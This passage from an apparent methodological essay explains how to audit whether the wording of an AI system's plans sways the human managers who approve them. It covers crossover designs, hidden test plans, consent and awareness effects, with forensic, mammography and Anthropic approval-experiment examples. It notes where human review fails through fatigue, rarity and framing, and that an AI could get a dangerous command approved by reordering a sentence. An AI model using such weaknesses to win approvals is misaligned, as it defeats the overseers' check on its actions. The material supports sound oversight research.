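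The procedure's 95% confidence intervals also contain the true effect less often than they should. With figures matched to the welfare survey, Liu and Zhang calculated that the intervals contain it 92.4% of the time when the carryovers are equal, and as little as 43.3% of the time when the carryovers differ by 0.19 points. *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (Senn, 2022) notes in its abstract that researchers still use the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

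The auditor should instead choose the analysis before seeing any verdicts, then calculate how much carryover would overturn the result. For a positive effect, Liu and Zhang's formula doubles the lower end of the confidence interval. In the previous section's audit, the paired estimate was 12 points with an interval from 2.7 to 21.3, so the effect would stop being statistically significant if cB exceeded cA by 5.4 points or more.

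Memory and the wish for consistency would instead shrink the measured effect, so if they were at work, the true effect would be larger than 12 points. They can't explain the finding away, but something like the phone call to the engineer could. In eight papers whose data Liu and Zhang analysed, the estimated difference in carryover averaged 35% of the measured effect. It made the effect look too small in five of the papers and too large in the other three, where it averaged at most 24% of the estimate. For the audit, 24% would be about 3 points, which is less than 5.4. But those papers studied survey answers, and nobody has made the same calculation for approvals of AI plans.

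### Longer gaps, other plans in between and first verdicts

Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, concludes that an adequate gap between treatments is the only defence against carryover. Drug researchers can base the gap on how quickly the body clears the drug. List notes that economic experiments rarely have anything comparable, and suggests trying several gaps in a pilot. An auditor could show the manager a random half of the plans again after two weeks and the rest after eight, keeping the original wording for some plans each time. She may reverse more of her verdicts after eight weeks, on reworded and unchanged plans alike, because her standards have drifted. But if the reversal rate for reworded plans exceeds the rate for unchanged plans by more at eight weeks than at two, she was probably still remembering her first verdicts at two weeks.

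Waiting helps only with influences that fade. A manager may forget her verdict within two months but still remember what the engineer told her on a call. The auditor can log these calls and, if they are common after one wording, put the engineer's answer in both versions of later plans.

Reviewing other plans between the two showings can make a repeat harder to recognise. Survey evidence suggests that filler questions matter little, but a manager who has handled 300 real plans since March has had far more to distract her than a survey respondent. Greenwald also describes camouflage, in which the experimenter varies several irrelevant features to draw attention away from the one under test. An auditor could change a plan's reference number and page layout. The same-wording repeats would need the same changes, or they would be easier to spot than the reworded plans.

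Using only the first verdict on each plan removes any influence from an earlier showing of that plan, but makes the estimate less precise. In the welfare survey, the standard error was 0.070 with first answers only and 0.033 with both. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) concludes that the amount of carryover needed to justify that loss in a drug trial is often substantial and unlikely to occur.

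The audit of 100 plans also favors using the pairs unless carryover is large. The standard error is about 9.7 points for the first verdicts alone and 4.7 for the pairs, so carryover would have to shift the paired estimate by roughly 8.5 points before the first verdicts gave a more accurate estimate on average. If the true effect is 12 points, a shift that large would require the manager to repeat about 70% of her verdicts from memory.

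Adding plans to the audit reduces random error but not the bias from carryover, so the paired estimate's interval narrows around the wrong value. An auditor with a hundred plans can reasonably use the paired estimate and report how much carryover would overturn it. With several thousand plans, the first verdicts alone give a precise enough estimate of the average effect.

### When one plan's wording affects the next plan

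Carryover can also occur when no plan appears twice. A manager who has just read that one update has a 5% chance of failing may be more impressed by the next, described as having "a 95% chance of working", because they compare it with the first. Similarly, in the car-salesman experiment, the larger lie made the smaller one seem mild.

If the auditor draws the wording separately for each plan, the wording of the previous plan is random too, so the auditor can measure its influence. Suppose a manager's approval rates look like this:

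| | Current plan in A | Current plan in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous plan in A | 60% | 48% |
| Previous plan in B | 65% | 53% |

A plan in wording A gets 12 points more approval than one in wording B, whichever wording the previous plan used. But a previous plan in wording A lowers approval of the current one by 5 points, presumably because the manager compares the two. An AI system that always used wording A would get 60% approval, compared with 53% for one that always used wording B. Switching the system entirely from wording B to wording A would therefore raise approval by 7 points, and an auditor who reported 12 would overstate the gain. If the favourable wording instead put the manager in a better mood for the next plan, the gain would exceed 12 points.

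Filling the list of draws in balanced sets of four makes a B more likely after an A, so the auditor should compare approval rates within each row of the table. Wording from more than one plan back may also affect a verdict, and a table like this can't capture a standard the manager has built up over weeks.

### Switching the wording by time block

To measure the effect of a consistent style, the auditor can use a switchback design, randomly picking one wording for all the plans in a block of time, such as a week. Each plan appears only once, so the manager has no earlier verdict on it to remember. For most of the week, the plans she has just read also have the same wording as the current one, as they would if the AI system always wrote that way.

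Carryover remains at the start of each block, when last week's style may still affect her standards. The same problem occurs in N-of-1 trials, which switch one patient repeatedly between treatments. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes a remedy called analytic washout, in which the researcher ignores outcomes from the beginning of each period. An auditor could likewise leave out every Monday's verdicts, but would have to assume how long carryover lasts and couldn't confirm this from the data. The auditor could instead model the carryover, but *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends designing the study to eliminate it where possible, because modeling requires further assumptions.

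The larger drawback is a smaller effective sample size. If the manager reviews 20 plans a week for 12 weeks, she gives 240 verdicts, but the wording is randomized only 12 times. An outage in one week can make her stricter about all 20 of that week's plans, which share the same wording. The auditor should therefore compare weeks instead of single plans. With three weeks for each wording, there are 20 possible schedules, so even if every week with wording A has a higher approval rate than every week with wording B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four weeks for each, there are 70 schedules, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A switchback audit with weekly blocks therefore needs at least eight weeks to reach the customary 0.05.

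Shorter blocks give more draws in the same time but also more boundaries at which carryover can occur. An auditor might start with weekly blocks and compare the Mondays that follow a change of wording with those that follow a week in the same wording. If approval differs, the earlier wording is still having an effect. With only a dozen Mondays, the auditor could detect only a large difference, so finding no difference wouldn't justify keeping Monday's verdicts in the analysis.

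## Hidden test plans in a live approval queue

To get a manager's ordinary verdict on a second version of a plan she has already judged, an auditor must show it to her without her noticing that it is a second version. The auditor can do this with a covert audit item, a test plan hidden among the real ones in her approval queue. Her decision on the test plan has no effect on the company's systems.

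Many audits don't need hidden test plans. To compare approval rates, the auditor can randomly assign wordings to the AI system's real plans, and every approval can take effect as usual because both wordings are true. The auditor needs hidden test plans to get a second verdict on the same plan, or a verdict on a plan with a flaw that the auditor put there, because real plans can't provide either.

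### Building a test plan

The auditor can disguise an earlier plan, invent a new one or substitute the text of a real one.

A disguised repeat has the same substance as an earlier plan but different surface details. Suppose the manager judged the checkout update in March, in wording A. In May the auditor submits another checkout update in wording B, with a new version number and date but the same 40 servers, the same 10-minute closure and the same chance of losing orders. The manager gave the March verdict during real work, so the auditor has to insert only the May plan. The disguise can affect the verdict, though, because a second update within two months may look less necessary than the first. Repeats that keep the original wording therefore need the same kind of disguise.

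An invented plan has no original version, so the auditor can write and check both wordings in advance, decide exactly how risky the plan is, and include a flaw that a careful manager should catch. But managers look things up. If the plan mentions a server that doesn't exist, a manager who searches for it will either guess that the plan is a test or conclude that the AI system is malfunctioning.

With substituted text, a real plan stays in the queue and the auditor changes what the approval screen shows. If the new text is an equivalent rewording, the manager's approval applies to the real plan, which can go ahead. But if the text describes something else, such as a dangerous command, the auditor has to discard her verdict and show her the true text before the AI system does anything.

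### Making it look ordinary

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a Texas crime laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, began slipping fake evidence into its analysts' casework in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes this large-scale program in detail. The evidence is made by a quality division that is separate from the analysts and reports to executive management. Its staff know the right answers because they control the material: blood with a known alcohol concentration, drugs that the police were about to destroy, and fingerprints from volunteers.

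The quality staff take a case number from the police department's records system at about the time of the supposed offence, invent a suspect and pick a street address within the city limits. They deliver the item to the police property room, where it gets a normal barcode and follows the same route as real evidence. Several police officers let the staff submit requests in their names. The staff then tell the named officer about the test so that he doesn't reveal it if an analyst calls with a question. An engineer whose name appears on a test plan would need the same warning.

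Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the quality staff submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms evidence, and the examiners giving them knew about the exercise. Without those, the analysts recognised 51 of 861, or 6%, but the rate varied a lot between sections:

| Section | Completed | Recognised |
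| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

These figures include only suspicions that analysts reported. To encourage reporting, the laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. According to Hundl and colleagues, the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme, which is a drawback if the aim is to observe ordinary behaviour.

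The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because a drug case counted as "satisfactory" if the analyst reported the expected substance. In one case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing and went ahead with the drug analysis, which ruled out the fingerprint work. The laboratory later added another check. An auditor of plans who records only "approved" or "rejected" could similarly miss a manager who approves the right plan under the wrong conditions.

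Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived in one batch. Two analysts who worked close together received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. One item's custody record listed the quality division. One examiner found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold it. Another said that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never examined it before, so at least one of the 51 was partly a lucky guess.

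In an approval queue, the equivalent clues would be the style of the text, the time it arrives, the plan number and the name of the account that created the file. If the AI system's real plans are wordy or contain small mistakes, a polished test plan would stand out. Managers who compare notes may also find that they received the same test plan. Before using any test plans, the auditor can mix five of them with 20 real ones and ask a colleague to pick out the five. Someone guessing at random will get one right on average, so a colleague who finds three or four has noticed something the auditor needs to fix.

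Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs in Houston needs at least two full-time people. The blood tubes there cost almost $29,000 in 2018, but most other sections spent little or nothing on supplies.

Most forensic laboratories still rely entirely on tests that the analysts know about, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020), which describes both logistical and cultural obstacles to blind testing. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that local and state laboratories are far less likely than federal ones to run blind tests. In 2018 it met representatives of seven laboratory systems, who were interested but named many obstacles. The researchers sorted these into eight challenges, including making realistic cases and paperwork, making sure that nobody releases a test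 result as a real one, paying for the tests and deciding what to measure.

### Stopping an approved test plan

Releasing a test result is more dangerous in an approval queue than in a laboratory, because an AI system may act on an approval within seconds. The block therefore belongs in the software that carries out plans. Before running a plan, the software checks the plan's number against a list of test plans and blocks the plan if it is listed. If the software can't read the list, it should hold every plan until it can.

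In case the first barrier fails, the auditor should also leave the test plan without any working instructions. A plan that says "install the checkout update", for example, would have no update attached. The auditor can then rehearse by approving a harmless test plan and confirming that nothing changes. The approval also shouldn't reach the AI system that supposedly wrote the plan, since the system might look for another way to carry it out.

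People can act on an approval too. If the customer-service team sees that the shop will close for 10 minutes on Sunday, it may warn customers about a closure that will never happen. The simplest precaution is to choose plans that nobody else acts on. The Houston laboratory took this approach in its fingerprint tests, inventing only property and other nonviolent crimes. Its examiners search only the local database for those, so the fictitious suspects stayed out of the state and federal databases.

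Rejections have consequences as well. A manager who rejects a reckless test plan may ask for limits on the AI system's access, or the company may use her verdict to train the next version. The auditor has to keep test verdicts out of the training data and any performance figures for the AI system or the manager.

All of these precautions depend on a sealed record, which the auditor completes before submitting the plan. It should contain:

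- the plan's number, and the number of the original if the plan is a repeat;
- both wordings, the one that chance selected and the exact text the manager will see;
- any deliberate flaw, and the verdict that a careful manager should give;
- the date by which the auditor will withdraw the plan;
- the names of everyone who knows about it.

Neither the managers nor the AI system should be able to open the record. The Houston laboratory now uses a case-management system that can hide which samples are tests from everyone outside the quality division. The auditor can also give a copy of the record to someone outside the audit, so that no one can later drop an embarrassing item or change the expected answer.

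The expected answer may still be wrong. A Houston analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and the quality staff found that they had contaminated the sample themselves. If several good managers reject a test plan that the auditor considered sound, the auditor should recheck the plan before drawing conclusions about the managers.

Once the manager has decided, or the deadline has passed, the auditor withdraws the plan. That includes cancelling any follow-up tasks it created, checking the logs to confirm that nothing ran and correcting the queue's statistics.

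### Anthropic's dangerous commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that showed substituted text to a large group of people. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user to approve commands one at a time. The company wanted to compare these human approvals with "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky and decides in the user's place.

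Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

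Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused, which is 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the human had approved, while humans refused only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the four-cell table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
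| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The split of 800 to 6 shows that the classifier clearly did better than the testers on these commands. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If testers who click quickly were more likely to see it late, the later group would have been less careful from the start. Randomizing the command's position for each tester would rule that out.

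Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure for human review, since the post announced that auto mode would become the default for several subscription plans. The post also gives no figure for how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them more willing to approve commands without checking them carefully.

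The 13.6% figure is also a poor guide to how people treat plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, not because they noticed something wrong with it, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely than permission requests.

The experiment measured whether people detect an error. It didn't measure whether wording affects them, because the dangerous command had no second description. The same method could test wording if the vendor substituted one of two equivalent texts, chosen at random:

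> Wording A: Free 40 GB of disk space by deleting the backup folder. No other copy of the backups exists.

> Wording B: Delete the backup folder, which will free 40 GB of disk space. No other copy of the backups exists.

Both texts state the same action, benefit and risk, but wording A opens with the benefit. If more testers approved the deletion in wording A, an AI system could get a dangerous command past people by changing the order of a sentence. With half of the 1,053 testers reading each text and a refusal rate near 13.6%, the 95% interval would extend about 4 percentage points either side of the measured difference. The vendor could give other testers a safe command in the same two styles, to see whether opening with the benefit raises approval of any command or mainly makes testers miss danger.

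Companies could run such tests on their own staff, but there is little sign that they do. In November 2026 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI companies are delegating their research to AI agents. It describes a system in which AI monitors check what the agents do and pass a few cases to human reviewers. Apollo has tested the automated approval checks of Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents at work. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it tested hired users approving commands, not the staff who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

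Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report what share of deliberately flawed proposals their staff override. They point to precedents outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are checking, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but doesn't disclose. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so a company would need to plant sound proposals too. If it wrote each proposal in two wordings, the company would also learn how far its reviewers depend on the agent's description.

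### Fingerprint examiners who re-judged their own cases

Professionals can change their minds about a case they once considered certain when they see it again in disguise. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) showed this with five fingerprint examiners who averaged 17 years of experience.

For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that he or she had declared a definite match in a real criminal case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study or the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the pair, without mentioning that it came from an old case. The colleague said the FBI had wrongly matched these prints when it identified an innocent man as the Madrid train bomber. The examiners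 had unlimited time and instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

One of the five again called the prints a match, three now called them a definite non-match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Dror and colleagues didn't report showing any old prints again without a story, so we don't know how often the examiners would have changed their verdicts anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study by Ulery and colleagues in which examiners sometimes reached different conclusions when they received the same evidence twice, even without a misleading story. But this inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain why four out of five examiners changed their verdicts. Even if each examiner had a one-in-four chance of changing a verdict on an unaltered repeat, the chance that at least four out of five would do so is less than 2%.

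The size of the effect is much less certain, and we can't use it to estimate the effect of wording. The story about Madrid was deliberately strong, and it gave the examiners new, false information, so the two presentations would fail the list check for equivalent descriptions. The examiners may also have taken an informal question about a famous mistake less seriously than a live case, since the FBI had already admitted its error and nobody's freedom depended on the answer.

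Auditors of plans can use the same method. The first verdicts in the fingerprint test came from ordinary work, years before anybody planned the test, and were already in the archive. A company that keeps its old plans and the managers' verdicts can draw plans from its archive at random and resubmit them, some reworded and some unchanged. The unchanged plans measure the noise, meaning how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same, which the fingerprint test did not measure.

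### How many test plans to insert

An auditor who inserts dangerous test plans into the queue has to keep them rare, because a manager who sees several dangerous plans a day may read differently from one who almost never sees any.

In a study of breast-cancer screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that the test cases were mixed with roughly 7,000 real ones. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. Nine months after the last test case, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer.

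| | In routine work (about 1% cancer) | In the laboratory (50% cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine work. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of the missed cancers were visible to experts who expected to find some.

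Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to rarity. When a target is rare, people stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report it. That should also produce fewer false alarms, as it did here, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The researchers argue that this should have made them less careful there, which would have made the effect smaller. They add that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because if half the mammograms in a real clinic showed cancer, the radiologists would know at once that something was wrong.

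For approvals, the finding means that a test full of dangerous plans will probably make managers look more vigilant than they are. Suppose a queue receives 400 real plans a month, four of them dangerous, and the auditor adds 20 test plans. If all 20 are dangerous, the share of dangerous plans rises from 1% to almost 6%, but if only one is, the share stays close to 1%. The auditor therefore mainly needs to limit the number of flawed plans. A wording audit can use many more items if most of them are repeats that resemble the rest of the queue in risk and type.

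There must be few enough tests that they don't crowd out real work. Houston's target is 5% of each section's monthly cases, which Hundl and colleagues describe as a manageable load that will eventually provide enough data to calculate error rates. The earlier example of a paired audit needed second showings of 100 reworded plans and 50 unchanged ones. At Houston's rate, a manager who reviews 200 plans in three months would receive only 10 test plans, so she would need almost four years to judge all 150. Fifteen managers could do it in three months, but the result would describe the group rather than any one of them.

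Test plans may be hard to hide from reviewers with a very small caseload, even if they make up only 5% of cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week, so 5% would be two or three a week for the whole team.

The auditor should also vary the intervals between test plans, because someone will notice if one arrives every Tuesday. During an emergency such as an outage, a fake plan takes attention away from real ones that can't wait, so the auditor needs a way to suspend the tests immediately.

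### Consent

Covert testing deceives people at work on behalf of someone who may have power over their careers. A manager who learns that some of the plans she reviewed were fake may feel that the company spied on her. She will also have spent real effort reviewing them. If the results reach her boss, the test becomes an evaluation of her that she never had the chance to object to. There is also a practical danger, because a manager who knows about hidden tests may mistake a real, reckless plan for a test and approve it.

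One argument for hidden tests is that approval is supposed to protect people such as the customers whose records an AI system may delete. They didn't agree to rely on a safeguard that nobody has checked, and they would be harmed if it failed. An open test can't fully replace a hidden one, because people may take more care when they know which plans are tests. Hidden tests can also help the people who decide on the plans. If refusals fall from 17% to 5% over a long session, the company has a reason to shorten sessions instead of blaming whoever was on duty when something went wrong.

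Staff may object to hidden tests less than managers fear. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that most views about hidden tests weren't particularly strong. Examiners whose laboratories used the tests were significantly more positive than those whose laboratories didn't. Experience with the tests may have made them more positive, but laboratories may also have been more likely to adopt the tests if their staff were already willing.

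Researchers usually ask for general consent in advance but give no notice of individual tests. The fingerprint examiners signed a form a few months beforehand, agreeing to be tested without their knowledge at any point in the next 12 months. The 14 radiologists gave written consent, and a hospital ethics board approved the study. None of the radiologists reported spotting a test case in nine months, which suggests that test cases can stay hidden even when people have consented to them. The next section covers how much a general suspicion of being tested changes verdicts.

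General consent doesn't cover every kind of deception. The examiners had agreed to a hidden test, but not specifically to a false story about a terrorist attack. An auditor of plans should therefore use the least deceptive method that can answer the question. Showing the manager a real plan in a randomly chosen wording doesn't involve telling her anything false. With a disguised repeat, she judges a plan that nobody intends to carry out. An invented plan with a dangerous flaw has the same problem, and may also give her a worse opinion of the AI system than it deserves.

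The consent form should state that test plans will appear over a set period, roughly how many to expect, what the auditor will record and who will see it. It should also state that individual results won't affect pay or promotion, and that managers should treat every plan as real, even if it looks suspicious. Employees may find it hard to refuse their own boss, so someone else should collect the forms and keep refusals private. The results will cover only those who agreed, who may be more confident reviewers than those who declined.

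An auditor sometimes has to reveal that a plan is a test before the audit ends. In the mammography study, a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a test case learned immediately that the case was a test, before anyone could act on the report. Likewise, if a manager starts calling engineers about a test plan or escalates it to the board, the auditor should tell her at once that it is a test and record the verdict she had reached by then.

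The other managers can learn about their test plans when the audit closes. The auditor should first ask which plans they suspected, because their answers would be unreliable once they had seen the list. The auditor should then show each manager her own test plans in both wordings, explain which verdicts changed and correct any false impression left by an invented plan. Each manager should also be able to withdraw her results. If a manager rejected the reckless test plan and then asked for limits on the AI system's access, the company should reconsider that request with her at this point.

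## What changes when deciders know they are tested

A manager who has agreed to hidden tests knows that some plans in her queue aren't real. She may read every plan more carefully, and the auditor would then measure a smaller wording effect than exists in ordinary work. If she also guesses that the audit is about wording, she may try to give the same verdict on differently worded versions of a plan. The auditor therefore has to find out what she knew and how much it affected her verdicts.

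### Four states of awareness

| What the manager knows | How her verdicts may change |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about any audit | No change, since this is ordinary work |
| Some plans are tests, but not which ones | More care with every plan, or more rejections |
| This plan is a test | A search for a planted flaw, or less care because nothing is at stake |
| The audit compares wordings | Deliberate consistency, or the answers she thinks the auditor wants |

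A decider can have either of the last two kinds of knowledge without the other. A manager may know that the audit is about wording but be unable to tell which plans are tests. Anthropic's hired testers, by contrast, knew that they were being evaluated but not on what.

A manager who expects tests may reject doubtful plans because approving a reckless one would embarrass her, while rejecting a sound one would have little consequence for her. She would then catch more flawed plans and seem more careful, even if she read them no more carefully than before. This is another reason to include sound plans among the tests.

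If knowing about the test changes approval equally under both wordings, the average wording effect stays the same. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose both where patients saw the material and where they didn't, although public health data indicated a decrease, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If telling deciders about a wording test lowered approval by 10 percentage points under both wordings, the gap between the wordings would not change, but the approval rates would no longer reflect ordinary work.

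The gap in approval rates between the two wordings changes if knowing about the test affects approvals under one wording more than the other. A manager who starts converting "95% chance of working" into "5% chance of failing" may approve fewer plans in wording A and about as many as before in wording B. If she learns about the audit between two showings of a plan, she may also become more cautious and reverse her decision, which can raise the reversal rate as an outage would.

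### Announced and unannounced observation

Researchers often use the term Hawthorne effect for a change in behaviour that comes from being studied. The name refers to a telephone factory near Chicago where, between 1924 and 1933, productivity rose among a group of workers whom managers supervised intensively for a research programme. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of it.

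In the eight studies of being observed or studied that they could combine, awareness multiplied the odds of the behaviour by 1.21 on average (95% interval 1.03 to 1.41). An effect that large would raise a manager's rejection rate for flawed plans from 50% to about 55%. But the results varied widely between tasks, as these four studies of clinicians show:

| Behaviour | Unannounced or unobserved | Announced or observed |
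| --- | --- | --- |
| Used hand rub when needed, intensive care | 29% | 45% |
| Followed hand hygiene rules, another intensive care unit | 47% and 48% | 55% and 56% |
| Prescribed antibiotics for a viral illness | 46% | 17% |
| Estimated a baby's weight to within 10% | 68% | 69% |

One explanation is that knowing they are being tested changes what people choose to do more than what they are able to do. A doctor can wash her hands more often when somebody is watching, but she can't estimate a baby's weight more accurately just because somebody will check. If this is right, knowing about the test should matter most for managers who could spot a bad plan but usually don't take the time.

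The antibiotics study suggests that hiding the purpose of an audit isn't enough to preserve ordinary behaviour. Its ten paediatricians had agreed to a study of communication and didn't know that the researchers were interested in prescribing.

None of the four studies assigned awareness at random, so other differences may have contributed. In the first hand hygiene study, the unannounced observation came ten months before the announced one, and the observers' procedures differed. McCambridge and colleagues also found three studies of health professionals that used control groups and showed no effect. They concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and little is known about when awareness matters or how much.

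Of the experiments in the review, the one with academic peer reviewers comes closest to plan approval, because reviewers read a document and judge it. The researchers told 149 reviewers that they were in a study and didn't tell 316 others. The two groups' reviews didn't differ in quality. But peer reviewers already know that an editor will read their work, whereas a manager may believe that nobody will look at her approvals again.

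Testing laboratories provide another comparison, because they can receive test samples either openly or disguised as real work. Mejia and colleagues cite two studies from the 1970s that covered 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories. In both, the laboratories missed more drugs in blind tests, where they didn't know that a sample was a test. In the blind tests they also reported more drugs that weren't there in the first study, but fewer in the second. A 2001 study of blood-lead testing at two large state laboratories also found higher error rates in blind tests, and suggested that the laboratories made special efforts on samples they knew were tests.

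According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it measures a real sample only once. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some laboratories also recalibrate their instruments and stop other work while they handle a test. A manager could similarly phone an engineer about every plan she believes is a test.

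A high score on an open test can come from an easier test rather than extra effort. Mejia and colleagues note that some commercial tests for forensic laboratories are easier than real casework. To isolate the effect of awareness, an auditor has to use equally difficult plans in the open and hidden tests.

### Guessing what the auditor wants

A manager who knows that the audit compares wordings might try to produce the result she thinks the auditor wants, which researchers call an experimenter demand effect. She might exaggerate the effect of wording to help a researcher who seems to expect one, or suppress it because her company wants to show that its approvals are reliable.

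Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people respond differently when they know what researchers expect to find. They repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people and told a random part of the sample the hypothesis. One of the five was a framing experiment about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some people read an article that emphasised the group's right to free speech, and others read one that only described the request. Learning the hypothesis didn't reliably change the effect of the framing or the effects in the other four experiments.

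The researchers then offered some people 25 cents to answer in line with the hypothesis. The offer increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5 among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. It had no detectable effect in two samples from a survey company.

Many respondents didn't take in what they had been told. Without any information, an average of 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the framing experiment, telling respondents the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 points. If a notice changes the beliefs of 14 people in 100, even a 20-point change in the framing effect among those people would move the overall result by less than 3 points. A manager is likely to pay more attention to a notice from her employer, so the survey results are only weak evidence that she wouldn't react to it.

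In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately created experimenter demand in both directions instead of trying to eliminate it. About 19,000 people took part in online experiments with 11 standard tasks, such as working for pay or dividing money. Some read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and others read the opposite. If people tend to comply and any demand already present is weaker than these cues, normal behaviour lies between the two results.

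The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations when experimenters only stated what they expected, and 0.6 when they used a stronger cue, "You will do us a favor if you...". For a yes-or-no verdict with approval near 50%, those figures would correspond to about 6 and 30 percentage points. A hint from an employer may influence people more like the request for a favour than like a stranger's stated expectation.

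An auditor can use the same method on the wording effect. Imagine that managers approve plans at these rates:

| | Cue to approve more | No cue | Cue to approve less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording A | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| Wording B | 57% | 54% | 51% |

After allowing for demand, the gap could be as small as 63 − 57 = 6 points or as large as 69 − 51 = 18. Ignoring sampling error, the wording effect is therefore positive unless managers already felt more pressure than the cues created. The cue can be truthful, because the auditor can sincerely expect people who read it to approve more plans, or fewer.

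de Quidt and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to the effect of pay on effort. The weaker cues left an uncertainty equal to about 11% of the effect, and even the stronger ones couldn't explain it away. They also tried giving the same cue to the paid and unpaid groups, so that both would have similar beliefs about what the researchers wanted. The resulting estimates were within 10% of the original. This supports giving managers who read wording A and managers who read wording B exactly the same information about the audit.

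Other recent work also finds limited demand effects. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could create a false result by using cues to push the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. It covered four well-known effects, in a laboratory and two online groups, and found no evidence that the cues eliminated or reversed any of them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

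But one exception resembles a wording audit. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic studied the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one identified person than to a larger group of anonymous people. The effect disappeared once the researchers told people about it. A manager who learns that wording may be distorting her approvals has a reason to change her answers, because she presumably wants to judge the plan rather than its wording, whereas a respondent who learns that a researcher expects her to prefer friendly news has no particular reason to.

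### Randomising the notice

The auditor can measure the influence of awareness by randomly choosing who gets advance notice of the audit, separately from the wording. This is a two-by-two design. With 100 verdicts in each cell, the results might be:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Notice | 58% | 52% | 6 points |

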